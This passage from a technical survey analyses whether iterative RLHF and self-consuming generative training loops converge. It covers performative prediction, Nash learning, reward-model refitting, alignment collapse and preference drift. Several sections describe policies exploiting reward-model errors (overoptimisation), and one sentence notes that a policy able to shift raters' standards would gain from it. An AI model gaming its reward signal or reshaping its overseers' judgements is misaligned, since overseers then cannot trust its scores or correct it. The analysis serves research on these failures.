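The KL penalty supplies the first term, which pulls the policy towards the equilibrium. The second term comes from the circular preferences, which push the policy around it. With a step size of η = 1 and no penalty, the error grows by about 4% a step, so the policy spirals outwards. The error still grows by 3% at β = 0.01, but shrinks by 5% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, reducing η below about 0.24 also makes the policy converge.

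Small steps within one training run are a poor guide to whole retraining rounds, though. A developer who trains fully against last round's policy, held fixed as the opponent, effectively uses η = 1/β. The loop gain near the equilibrium is then about 0.29/β, so convergence requires β above 0.29. The threshold is about 0.1 for the three raters, whose majorities are only two to one.

Munos and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by changing the opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy trains against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy. They prove that

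KL(π⋆ ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π) + 2η²

where π⋆ is now the equilibrium of the penalised game. This has the same form as the halving loop with a disturbance, and for a constant step size the long-run bound is 2η/β. The circular push drops out because its contribution is proportional to one half minus the equilibrium policy's penalised win rate against the opponent. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so this contribution is never positive.

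If the step size shrinks suitably, the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). For β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The final policy converges, whereas many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which takes a lot of memory to store for language models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) improves the rate to geometric, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but each step requires two policy updates.

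Both proofs assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a neural network, changing one changes others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies self-play with shared parameters. Its Lyapunov function is exploitability, the margin by which the best possible opponent beats the policy in the penalised game. Exploitability shrinks geometrically to a floor set by approximation error if β is at least s²/m. Here s is an upper bound on how fast the policy changes with its parameters, and m measures how steep the training objective is when the policy is exploitable.

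Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether this condition is necessary or only a limit of their proof. In a synthetic game, exploitability sometimes rose during training under every existing method they tested, which suggests the difficulty is real. They remove the condition by adding a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its recent versions. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model this way, and a larger model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained with plain self-play 56% of the time. This is evidence of better answers, but it doesn't test whether training converges over repeated rounds with human raters.

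### Refitting the reward model

Ordinary RLHF refits the reward model each round, but this creates no feedback under ideal conditions. Suppose preferences are fixed, some set of scores reproduces them exactly, and the reward model can represent those scores. The training loss for each pair of answers is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true one. The correct scores achieve this for every pair at once, so they are the best fit however often each pair appears, as long as every pair appears sometimes. With unlimited data, each refit therefore returns the same reward model (up to a constant), whatever policy produced the answers. The loop gain is zero, and full optimisation reaches the equilibrium in one round.

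Real datasets are finite, and those sampled from a well-trained policy are very uneven. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 22,000 times as often as the other. Among 100,000 pairs drawn from it, only about nine contain both answers. The next reward model would estimate the gap between them from those nine choices, so chance could change the estimate a lot. Keeping the earlier comparisons in the training data avoids this.

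The ideal argument fails when no scores fit the preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward then depends on the policy that generated the answers, because the fit must reproduce each answer's average win rate against that policy.

In the three-rater example, this can make the loop cycle even though no rater's preferences change. Suppose the policy almost always gives answer 1. Answer 3 beats it two times in three and answer 2 loses to it two times in three, so the refitted reward model ranks answer 3 first and answer 2 last. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the next policy gives answer 3 about 1,000 times as often as answer 1. The following round moves to answer 2, and the one after that returns to answer 1. The uniform policy is an equilibrium of this loop, but the loop gain near it is about 0.38/β, so it is stable only if β is above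 0.38.

Circular preferences are not needed for this kind of instability. In the following made-up example, people agree completely, but the reward model is too simple. Let each answer be a single number y, such as a measure of how detailed it is, and let its true utility be

y − y²/2

which is highest at y = 1. The reward model is a straight line with slope φ and an intercept. Raters score answers from the current policy by their true utility, and the developer fits the line by least squares. The reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1).

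1. The trained policy is proportional to exp(−y²/2) · exp(φy/β), which is the normal distribution N(φ/β, 1). Training moves the mean and leaves the spread alone.
2. For normally distributed answers, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the utility curve. That slope is 1 − y, and its average is 1 minus the policy's mean.
3. One retraining round is therefore φ_new = 1 − φ/β.

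At equilibrium, the slope is β/(1 + β) and the mean answer is 1/(1 + β). Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1/β, so the loop gain is 1/β. If β is above 1, the squared distance falls in every round, so it is a Lyapunov function.

| β | Loop gain | Slope φ in successive rounds | Mean answer at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 |
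| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, … | 2/3 |

With β = 0.5, the first reward model is trained on answers around 0, where more detail is better, so its slope is 1. The policy moves to a mean of 2, well past the ideal. More detail is worse there, so the refitted slope is −1 and the policy moves to −2. The next round moves its mean to 6. Average utility has fallen from −0.5 to −12.5, even though each reward model was the best linear fit to the answers it was trained on.

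A developer can make this loop stable by raising β, but that also keeps the policy closer to the reference. At β = 2, the slope settles at 2/3 and the mean answer at 1/3, while the ideal answer is 1. The loop converges only when β is above 1, so the mean answer in any stable version settles less than halfway to the ideal.

The linear reward model makes the equilibrium unstable when β is small, but it doesn't change the equilibrium mean. A policy trained on the true utility with the same penalty would also have a mean of 1/(1 + β). A reward model with a y² term could represent the utility exactly, and the loop gain would then be zero at any β, so the developer could use β = 0.1 and reach a mean of 0.91. Damping the update, for example by moving the slope only halfway to its refitted value, would also stabilise the loop at β = 0.5 without moving its equilibrium. A developer who can adjust only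 β therefore has to trade quality for stability, but RLHF in general doesn't impose that trade-off.

### Does the retraining theorem apply?

Wolf and colleagues put RLHF into the framework of performative prediction by treating the reward model as the model being retrained. The distribution map then includes training a policy against the reward model and sampling answers from that policy. A reward model is performatively stable if a full round of RLHF leaves it unchanged.

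They argue that this map generally has no bounded sensitivity, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence. A small change in the reward model can change the best policy a great deal. This is clearly right when there is no KL penalty, because if two answers have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can switch the best policy from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Their experiments optimise the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

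A KL penalty restores a bound, at least for the exact optimum. If two reward models differ by at most δ on every answer, the log-odds between any two answers differ by at most 2δ/β under the resulting policies, so the probability of any set of answers differs by at most δ/(2β). ε is therefore finite if the scores change smoothly with the reward model's parameters and the distances between answers are bounded. In the straight-line example, ε is exactly 1/β.

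But a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. At the β = 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues use, a lead of 0.001 in score gives odds of 22,000 to 1 at the optimum, and the bound above allows the probabilities to move by up to 5,000 times the change in scores. They train for a limited number of steps, which may keep the policy from moving that far but also makes the result depend on chance and on the starting policy. The same reward model therefore may not produce the same data twice.

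The theorem also requires the reward model's loss to curve upwards, and optimising the policy weakens this curvature. An optimised policy produces more pairs of identical answers, which provide no information about the reward gap between different answers. In the two-answer example, the average loss has a curvature of about 0.1 when the policy gives both answers equally often, but about 0.00002 under the optimal policy for β = 0.1. A weaker KL penalty can therefore raise ρ = εL/γ both by increasing ε and by reducing γ.

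Yet the true loop gain in that example is zero because the reward model can represent the preferences exactly, so the loop can converge in a single round even when ρ is very large. For RLHF, I think the theorem is more useful as a list of things that could go wrong than as a test of whether a particular loop is stable. How well the reward model fits the preferences may matter more than any of the constants in ρ.

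### Policies that change what happens next

So far, each prompt has received one answer, and the policy has not affected later prompts. In a long conversation, an answer changes what the user asks next, and over time a deployed policy may change how users respond in general. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the retraining theorem to such cases. Its environment has a set of states, such as stages of a conversation. Each action earns a reward and leads to a next state with some probability, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy.

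They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A discount factor g between 0 and 1 sets the weights, so that an event k steps ahead counts gᵏ. Their sensitivity assumption is that when d changes by one unit, the rewards change by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. In each round, the developer finds the best occupancy measure for the current environment, minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖². They prove that retraining converges geometrically to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

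λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − g)⁴

where S is the number of states. The proof can't follow the earlier one directly because the set of achievable occupancy measures changes whenever the transition probabilities do. Mandal and colleagues instead work with the dual problem, a mathematically equivalent version in which the changing constraints become part of the objective, and show that retraining is a contraction there.

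With one state and no weight on future rewards (g = 0), the condition is only λ > 24ε_r. With 10 states, g = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transition probabilities, λ must exceed about 76,000. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so a penalty that large would outweigh it and the policy would learn almost nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker penalties may also work. Still, the theorem is of little use as a guarantee for long conversations with a realistic number of states.

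As in performative prediction, the stable policy need not be the best one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, where using the first more often lowers its reward and raises the reward of the second. Always choosing the second is stable, but using the first a quarter of the time earns more. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the best policy when the penalty is strong enough compared with the environment's response. The algorithm estimates the effect of a change by trying slightly altered policies, so it needs far more deployments than ordinary retraining.

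Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the sensitivity assumption, which he calls hard to verify, and uses mixtures of policies, as Farina and Perdomo do. He proves that a no-regret method reaches "local" stability with an error that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds, without assuming anything about how the environment responds. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, so a better strategy that leads through rarely visited states can go unnoticed.

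Global stability compares the mixture with every other policy on the states that the other policy would visit. Mandal constructs an environment in which no mixture comes close to global stability, even though one is exactly locally stable. In performative prediction, by contrast, mixtures always work for convex losses. He recovers an approximate global guarantee if deployed policies can change the transition probabilities only by a limited amount, with an error that grows with that amount. The rewards can respond without limit, so if a chatbot changes how people judge its answers but not what they ask next, the error is zero. As with Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, though, the latest policy may be cycling.

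### Models that reward themselves

In some training loops the model replaces the raters too. A self-rewarding language model scores its own answers and trains on those scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a simplified version, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The KL penalty in each round is measured from the current model.

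Their measure of progress is the policy condition number κ. For each prompt, take the probability of the model's favourite answer and divide 1 by it, then average over prompts. A κ of 1 means complete confidence. They prove that after T rounds

κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U)

where U is a fixed limit and q is below 1 and gets smaller as the number of samples per round grows. On their account, this contraction explains why a poor initial model does little lasting harm.

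The theorem's result follows largely from its assumptions. It assumes that the favourite answer's probability never falls below some constant c, for any prompt in any round. By definition, κ is then at most 1/c in every round, including the first. So in the theorem's bound on the final model's error, the part due to a poor start is never larger than the part that remains permanently.

Models can also diverge from each other while κ shrinks. With unlimited data, the update in this simplified loop is π_new ∝ π^(1+1/β), which multiplies all log-odds by 1 + 1/β. Suppose two models choose between the same two answers, and one gives the first answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. With β = 1, after seven rounds the first model gives that answer 99.4% of the time and the second 0.6%. κ has fallen from about 2 to 1.006 in both, but each model now almost always gives the answer it slightly favoured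 at the start. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds produce internal consistency and do not fit an external preference.

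## Does retraining the reward model correct its errors or entrench them?

A self-rewarding model can grow more confident without getting better, because nothing outside the loop corrects it. In ordinary RLHF, new human judgements should provide that correction each time the developer refits the reward model. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how well this works.

### Why fresh judgements should help

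Overoptimisation means that the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse in people's judgement. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, which include both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. As the policy changes, fewer of the stored human judgements concern answers like the ones it now gives.

Reward model drift is change from round to round in what a reward model scores highly or in how accurate it is. Even a frozen reward model's accuracy can drift, because the answers it scores change. Some drift is desirable, since a reward model too simple to fit people's preferences across all possible answers has to change to stay accurate on the current ones.

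*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more judgements on the first policy's answers don't solve this problem if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited judgements, training finds the best approximation for those answers, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers.

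Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model by reweighting old judgements rather than collecting new ones. If the current policy gives each answer in a stored pair ten times as often as the first policy did, that pair gets a weight of 100. In tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard RLHF. However, their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound as a largest weight of 1.

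Reweighting also leaves the feedback loop in place. With unlimited data, it gives the same reward model as fresh judgements on the current policy would, and therefore the same loop gain. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that refining the reward repeatedly can reduce its mismatch with current answers, but also keeps changing the policy's objective.

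### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of repeated refitting. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and trained a 410-million-parameter policy. The reward models they trained had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the simulated rater compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the researchers refit the reward model, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

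Refitting the reward model helped a great deal. In the first round, the rater's score for the policy's answers fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the base model (a KL divergence above about 200). By the fourth round, the rater's score stayed positive at such distances with every tested method of combining the preference data. The gap between the reward model's score and the rater's score also narrowed. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

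Average scores understated the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores, they found that in every round the mismatch between the reward model and the rater grew again as the policy moved far from the base model. Errors in the highest scores matter most because training makes the answers that receive them more common.

Training the reward model on all past comparisons worked best, but by the fourth round that meant about 4,000 comparisons, versus 1,000 for a model trained only on the latest round. Sampling from every round while keeping the total at 1,000 was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. The benefit therefore probably comes more from the amount of data than from including data on earlier policies.

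The experiments also tested combining old reward models instead of old data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights of past reward models did not clearly beat using the latest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average score from the rater stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies trained with the same data handling but restarted from the base model improved every round. Starting partway between the base model and the previous round's policy improved the average score, but the worst seeds still scored poorly.

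Wolf and colleagues say falling entropy partly explains the failure to recover, meaning that the policy concentrates its probability on fewer answers. PPO learns by comparing the scores of different answers, so a policy with little variety has little to learn from, even if the new reward model is accurate. Restarting removes the policy from the state that passes between rounds and leaves only the data, but the developer gives up whatever a longer run of training could have gained.

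These results suggest that the loop gain is below 1 for the pooled, restarted version if the rater does not change, but four rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle.

### How the policy moves the reward model

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that standard training ignores how changing the policy affects its later scores, since its answers become the next reward model's training data. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) moves first and a follower (the reward model) responds.

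Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. The policy's objective, J(θ, φ), is its average score minus the KL penalty, and φ⋆(θ) is the reward model that best fits the answers policy θ produces. The derivation is easiest to follow when raters give each answer a numerical score.

1. At the best fit φ⋆, the slope of the reward model's average loss is zero.
2. A small change in θ makes some answers more common in the training data. The slope is then no longer zero at the old φ⋆, so the best fit moves.
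3. Putting slightly more weight on an answer y moves the best fit in the direction I(y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y; φ⋆), where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on that answer and H is the curvature of the average loss. Statisticians call I(y) the influence function.
4. This movement changes the scores of all the policy's answers. If g is the average slope of those scores with respect to φ, then extra weight on y changes the average future score in proportion to g · I(y).
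5. By the chain rule, the full effect of θ on the objective is ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ⋆/dθ). Standard RLHF uses only the first term. The second is the parameter-steering term.

Combining the two terms gives the same update as ordinary policy training on an effective reward:

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

A policy can become safer by taking account of its influence on its own grader, because honest raters do the regrading. If the developer fits the reward model by least squares, with an intercept and no extra penalty, the model's errors on the current answers average to zero, so the average score of those answers after the refit equals their average true utility. A policy that maximises its average score after the refit, minus the KL penalty, therefore maximises average true utility minus that penalty. Standard RLHF instead uses the score before the refit. This argument assumes that the raters' standards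 stay fixed, since a policy that could change those standards would gain from doing so.

### A stable loop that settles in the wrong place

A small example shows what can go wrong without the steering term. Let each answer be a number y with true utility 2y − y², which is highest at y = 1. The reward model is a line through zero, r = φy, and the policy gives a single answer in each round. The term 0.1y² stands in for the KL penalty, with β = 0.2. In each round, the policy takes one gradient step of size 0.5, then the developer refits φ to the true utility of the new answer.

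| Round | Answer y | Score before refit | True utility, and score after refit | Slope φ after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Each refit makes the reward model's score for the current answer exactly right but leaves its slope positive, so it still gives larger answers higher scores when smaller ones would be better. From round two on, each policy update raises the score given by the reward model from before the next refit, but lowers the true utility.

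The distance from the limit shrinks by 60% every round, so the squared distance is a Lyapunov function and the loop is stable. However, its equilibrium is in the wrong place, unlike in the earlier straight-line example, where the equilibrium was correct but could be unstable. Adding the steering term changes the slope of the reward from φ to the true slope, 2 − 2y, and the policy then settles at 0.91, with a utility of 0.99.

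Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure "alignment collapse", in which a policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and produces data that reinforce the same errors. For a linear reward model with many features, they prove that small reward model updates can lead to an equilibrium beyond the best point, much as in the table. They also simulated answers with 50 features, only three of which affected true utility, and found that the standard policy increasingly used the other 47 to raise its score.

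Their experiments with neural networks show when collapse is likely. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and learned from the latest 50 answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem. Storing 500 answers instead of 50 did not reliably help, but keeping every past answer let the standard policy come close to the best one.

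Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too weak to represent true utility. The result with larger layers fits this conclusion, but the small network also did well when it could learn from the full history, so its size alone can't explain the collapse. It seems to have had enough capacity to learn where the best answer was, but not enough to retain this after the relevant answers had left its training data.

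### Putting the missing term back

The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to each answer's score. Computing the term exactly requires inverting H, which has as many rows and columns as the reward model has parameters. Gauthier and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix and look only at how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. With numerical ratings, the correction becomes

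−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where U is true utility and ∇r is the slope of the score with respect to φ. It lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones.

A developer doesn't know U, so a "lookahead" version compares the last two reward models instead. If the latest refit lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated it. In the language-model test below, this method correctly identified whether the score was too high or too low for 93% of the candidate answers.

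The test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a smaller reward model with only its final layer trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A separate model then compared the finished policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions built around common misconceptions.

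The version that had access to the simulated rater's preferences beat standard RLHF by 440 wins to 256, with 121 ties. The lookahead version won by 242 to 201, with 374 ties (p = 0.029).

The version with the larger margin consulted the simulated rater when choosing answers and standard RLHF did not, so that margin isn't a fair measure of what foresight adds. The lookahead comparison is fairer but much weaker. Its p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

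Another limitation is that the simulated rater was a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which scored answers by the probability it assigned them. The experiment's "true preferences" therefore did not measure truthfulness. Correcting the policy towards them may have helped on TruthfulQA simply by keeping the policy closer to the original model. Because the experiment compared finished policies, it also can't show whether the standard loop got worse over its 500 rounds.

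The theory requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, so that the best fit is unique and H has an inverse. Gauthier and colleagues found that this condition failed at all 81 points they checked during a neural-network run. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version computed with H⁻¹ (an average cosine similarity of 0.96). That supports the approximation in a small simulation but does not extend the theorem to large reward models.

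### Updating after every batch

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the policy trains for thousands of steps between refits of the reward model. Online RLHF updates both models after every small batch of judgements, which gives the reward model less time to become outdated. But *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), reports that earlier online methods "tank after training on some number of batches".

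Asghari and colleagues used a policy with 9 billion parameters, batches of 64 prompts, and a simulated rater, which is a much larger model trained on real human choices. Developers can avoid the decline by reverting to a policy from before it began, or delay it by lowering the learning rate, but both remedies reduce performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline with a small change to the policy update, which they call an affirmative nudge.

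The update weights the gradient for each answer by the reward model's probability that a rater would choose it, minus one half. If the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B, A's weight is 0.2 and B's is −0.2, so training pushes A up and B down equally. The nudge adds a small constant to both weights. A constant of 0.05 changes them to 0.25 and −0.15.

It is not obvious why this works. If training averaged over all the policy's answers, weighted by probability, the constant would cancel, because raising some probabilities lowers others. The method instead favours the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 sampled answers, so the constant cancels only partly. Plausibly, training that pushes rejected answers down as hard as it pushes chosen ones up moves probability onto answers nobody has rated, and the nudge counteracts this.

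The nudge stops the decline without changing the reward model or the rater's judgements, so the instability seems to arise largely in the policy update. The decline is therefore weak evidence for alignment collapse. The KL penalty in this method may offer little protection, because it pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions, and that average can drift with the policy.

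With the nudge, frequent updating was very effective. A version that also chose the most informative pairs of answers to compare needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its data from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic method that pools all past judgements and restarts both models every 400 batches, much like the best recipe in the four-round experiment. This method also did much better than offline RLHF.

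### Can the policy's search for errors be useful?

If training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors, it might also be a good way to find them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method called SAVE on this idea. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the reward model scores them. A second output of the reward model estimates the average score for that prompt. SAVE discards answers close to the average, then trains the reward model to score the good ones higher and the bad ones lower.

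With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy, accuracy reached only 76.5%, so the policy's changing answers contributed more than half of the gain. The better reward model also produced better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2%.

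A policy update can provably raise both the policy's objective and the reward model's loss, which makes the policy a source of hard examples for the reward model. But one condition of the proof is that the update increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's answers. The result therefore describes what happens during overoptimisation and doesn't show that retraining will repair the errors.

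SAVE also gets no new human judgements. If the reward model overrates an answer, that answer can end up in the "good" group, and training then raises its score further. The method is sensitive to how it forms the groups, and accuracy fell to about 69% when Wang and colleagues used the group's actual mean score instead of the learned estimate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise reports that retraining a reward model's final layer on labels made from its own scores brought only limited gains, and that adding information from the policy worked better.

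### What would reconcile the results

These experiments differ in how much past data they kept and whether they restarted the policy, which could explain most of the disagreement. Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they collected fresh judgements, kept all past data and restarted the policy. The small network that collapsed also received fresh judgements, but it kept only the latest 50 answers, and the policy was never restarted. When Gauthier and colleagues kept the full history, most of the problem disappeared. In the four-round experiment, only the policies carried over from round to round failed to recover.

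A reward model needs both the capacity to represent what people want and data varied enough to learn it from. In the example with the table, adding a y² term would help only if the data included at least two different answers, because one answer can't determine both coefficients. Without that term, the model would still be a straight line even if the data included two answers.

Fresh labels matter because a human judgement can contradict the reward model on an answer it overrates, which the model's own score cannot do. The gains from SAVE show that a reward model can sometimes use its existing knowledge more consistently, but they don't show that it can detect an error that all its scores share.

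An experiment could test this account by varying reward model size, data retention and policy restarts separately, and collecting fresh human judgements over dozens of rounds. After each refit, researchers would need to score the same fixed pairs of answers with the reward model and have people rate the policy's current answers. If the score differences settled while rated quality fell, that would suggest a stable but bad equilibrium, as in the table. If the differences kept changing while the raters' standards stayed fixed, the cause would more likely be a cycle or too little data.

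## What happens when people's preferences change with the model?

Fresh human judgements can correct a reward model only if the judges' standards stay the same. A deployed model may change those standards. For example, people who read thousands of its answers may come to expect its style. This is one form of preference drift, a change in what people want or approve of. Its effect is easiest to see by comparison with a simpler loop, in which preferences stay fixed and each model trains directly on the outputs people pick.

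### Training on what people pick

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures that users enlarged. A model trained on it therefore learns from the outputs of an earlier model that users selected.

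In their analysis, people see K outputs from the current policy and pick output y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is a fixed score. The next policy reproduces the distribution of the picks. There is no reward model and no KL penalty. When K is very large, one round is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(r(y))

After t rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(t · r). RLHF would produce the same policy with π₀ as the reference and β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. The implied penalty weakens every round, so the policy keeps moving until only the top-rated outputs are left. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this also happens with small K, provided the first model produces some top-rated outputs. A smaller K only slows the process. If two outputs start out equally likely and one scores 1 higher, the higher-scoring output's share after one round is 73% with a very large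 K and 62% when people choose between pairs.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the score was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal.

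Mixing in reference data from outside the loop prevented this. When two-thirds of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the synthetic share of the training set, s, is below 1/K, the policy's KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds log((1 − s)/(1 − Ks)). For pairs (K = 2) and s = 1/3, this bound is 0.69. It limits how far the policy can move from the reference data, but it doesn't show that the policy settles.

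Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that it does settle under the same condition. They measure the distance between two policies as the largest difference between the probabilities the policies give to any set of outputs. If that distance is d, we can pair the policies' draws so that their sets of K candidates differ with probability at most Kd. The picks from those sets differ with at most the same probability, and picks make up only a share s of the training data. One round therefore multiplies the distance by at most Ks, which is a contraction when s is below 1/K. For choices between pairs (K = 2), any synthetic share below 50% is enough.

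For larger shares with finite K, convergence is an open question. But Zhao and colleagues show that when K is effectively infinite, any amount of reference data gives a single equilibrium, provided the data include some top-rated outputs and the scores are suitably bounded.

Reference data also limit the effect of errors in the scores. Suppose two outputs score 1 and 0.99. Without reference data, the model eventually produces only the first, and an error of just over 0.005 in each score can make it produce only the second instead. With reference data and s below 1/K, score errors of at most δ change the probability of any set of outputs by at most δKs/(4(1 − Ks)) in every round. For pairs (K = 2), a synthetic share of 25% (s = 0.25) and δ = 0.1, the change is at most 2.5 percentage points.

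Zhao and colleagues also let raters disagree by adding a random amount to each candidate's score. When K is very large and there is no reference data, the output with the highest average of exp(score) wins, which can favour divisive outputs. If everyone gives A a score of 1, its average is 2.7. If half the raters give B a score of 2 and half give it −1, B's average is 3.9, so B takes over despite its lower mean score.

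This result depends on the random amounts being independent across candidates, as if a different person had scored each one. If each person instead judges all the candidates by their own taste, A and B both survive, and B settles at about 29%. A mixed population can therefore preserve variety, but only if each choice reflects a single person's taste.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

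In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models, each trained on real data, its own outputs and the other model's outputs. They prove that the pair converges to a single equilibrium if both use enough real data. They also give a condition on the sensitivity, smoothness and convexity constants from the retraining theorem. If the two models have the same constants, this condition requires ρ < 1/4, whereas a single model needs only ρ < 1.

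They also find that training on more human-picked outputs can make a model worse by the standard people used to pick them. In their example, which couples a text model to an image model, increasing the weight on human-picked text lowers the text model's own score at equilibrium. However, that equilibrium is unstable. Each full cycle through the two models multiplies a deviation in one direction by −1.64, so retraining would move away from it.

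The effect doesn't depend on instability, though. Suppose people's picks raise a caption's clarity by 1 each round and lower its detail by 1. Because the image model learns from the captions and the text model learns from the images, 80% of any lost detail carries over to the next round. Half of the lost detail also shows up as lost clarity in the next round, since vague pictures are hard to describe. Clarity is 1, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.22 in the first four rounds and eventually settles at −1.5. A developer who checked only the first three rounds would think the selection was helping.

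### When users change too

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds drifting preferences to the single-model loop. Each output y is described by a vector of features v(y), such as its topic or tone, scaled to length 1. A second vector w, of length at most 1, describes what users currently like. An output's score is w · v(y), which lies between −1 and 1 and is highest when the features match the preferences. Each round has three steps.

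1. Users see K outputs and pick y with probability proportional to exp(τ w · v(y)). The number τ sets how sharply they choose. At τ = 0 they pick at random.
2. The developer trains the next policy on a mixture of picks and reference data:

πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − s) · π_data(y) + s · (share of y among the picks)

3. Preferences move a fraction a of the way towards the new policy's average features:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · wₜ + a · (average of v(y) under πₜ₊₁)

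The state of the loop is the pair (π, w). The model assumes that users gradually come to prefer whatever they are shown, and that their original tastes have no lasting effect.

### How an early lead locks in

With no reference data (s = 1), the policy can end up producing any single output and nothing else. Once it does, users choose among identical copies, so retraining leaves the policy unchanged. Users' preferences move towards that output's features until they match. The policy and preferences are then in equilibrium, even if users disliked the output at the start.

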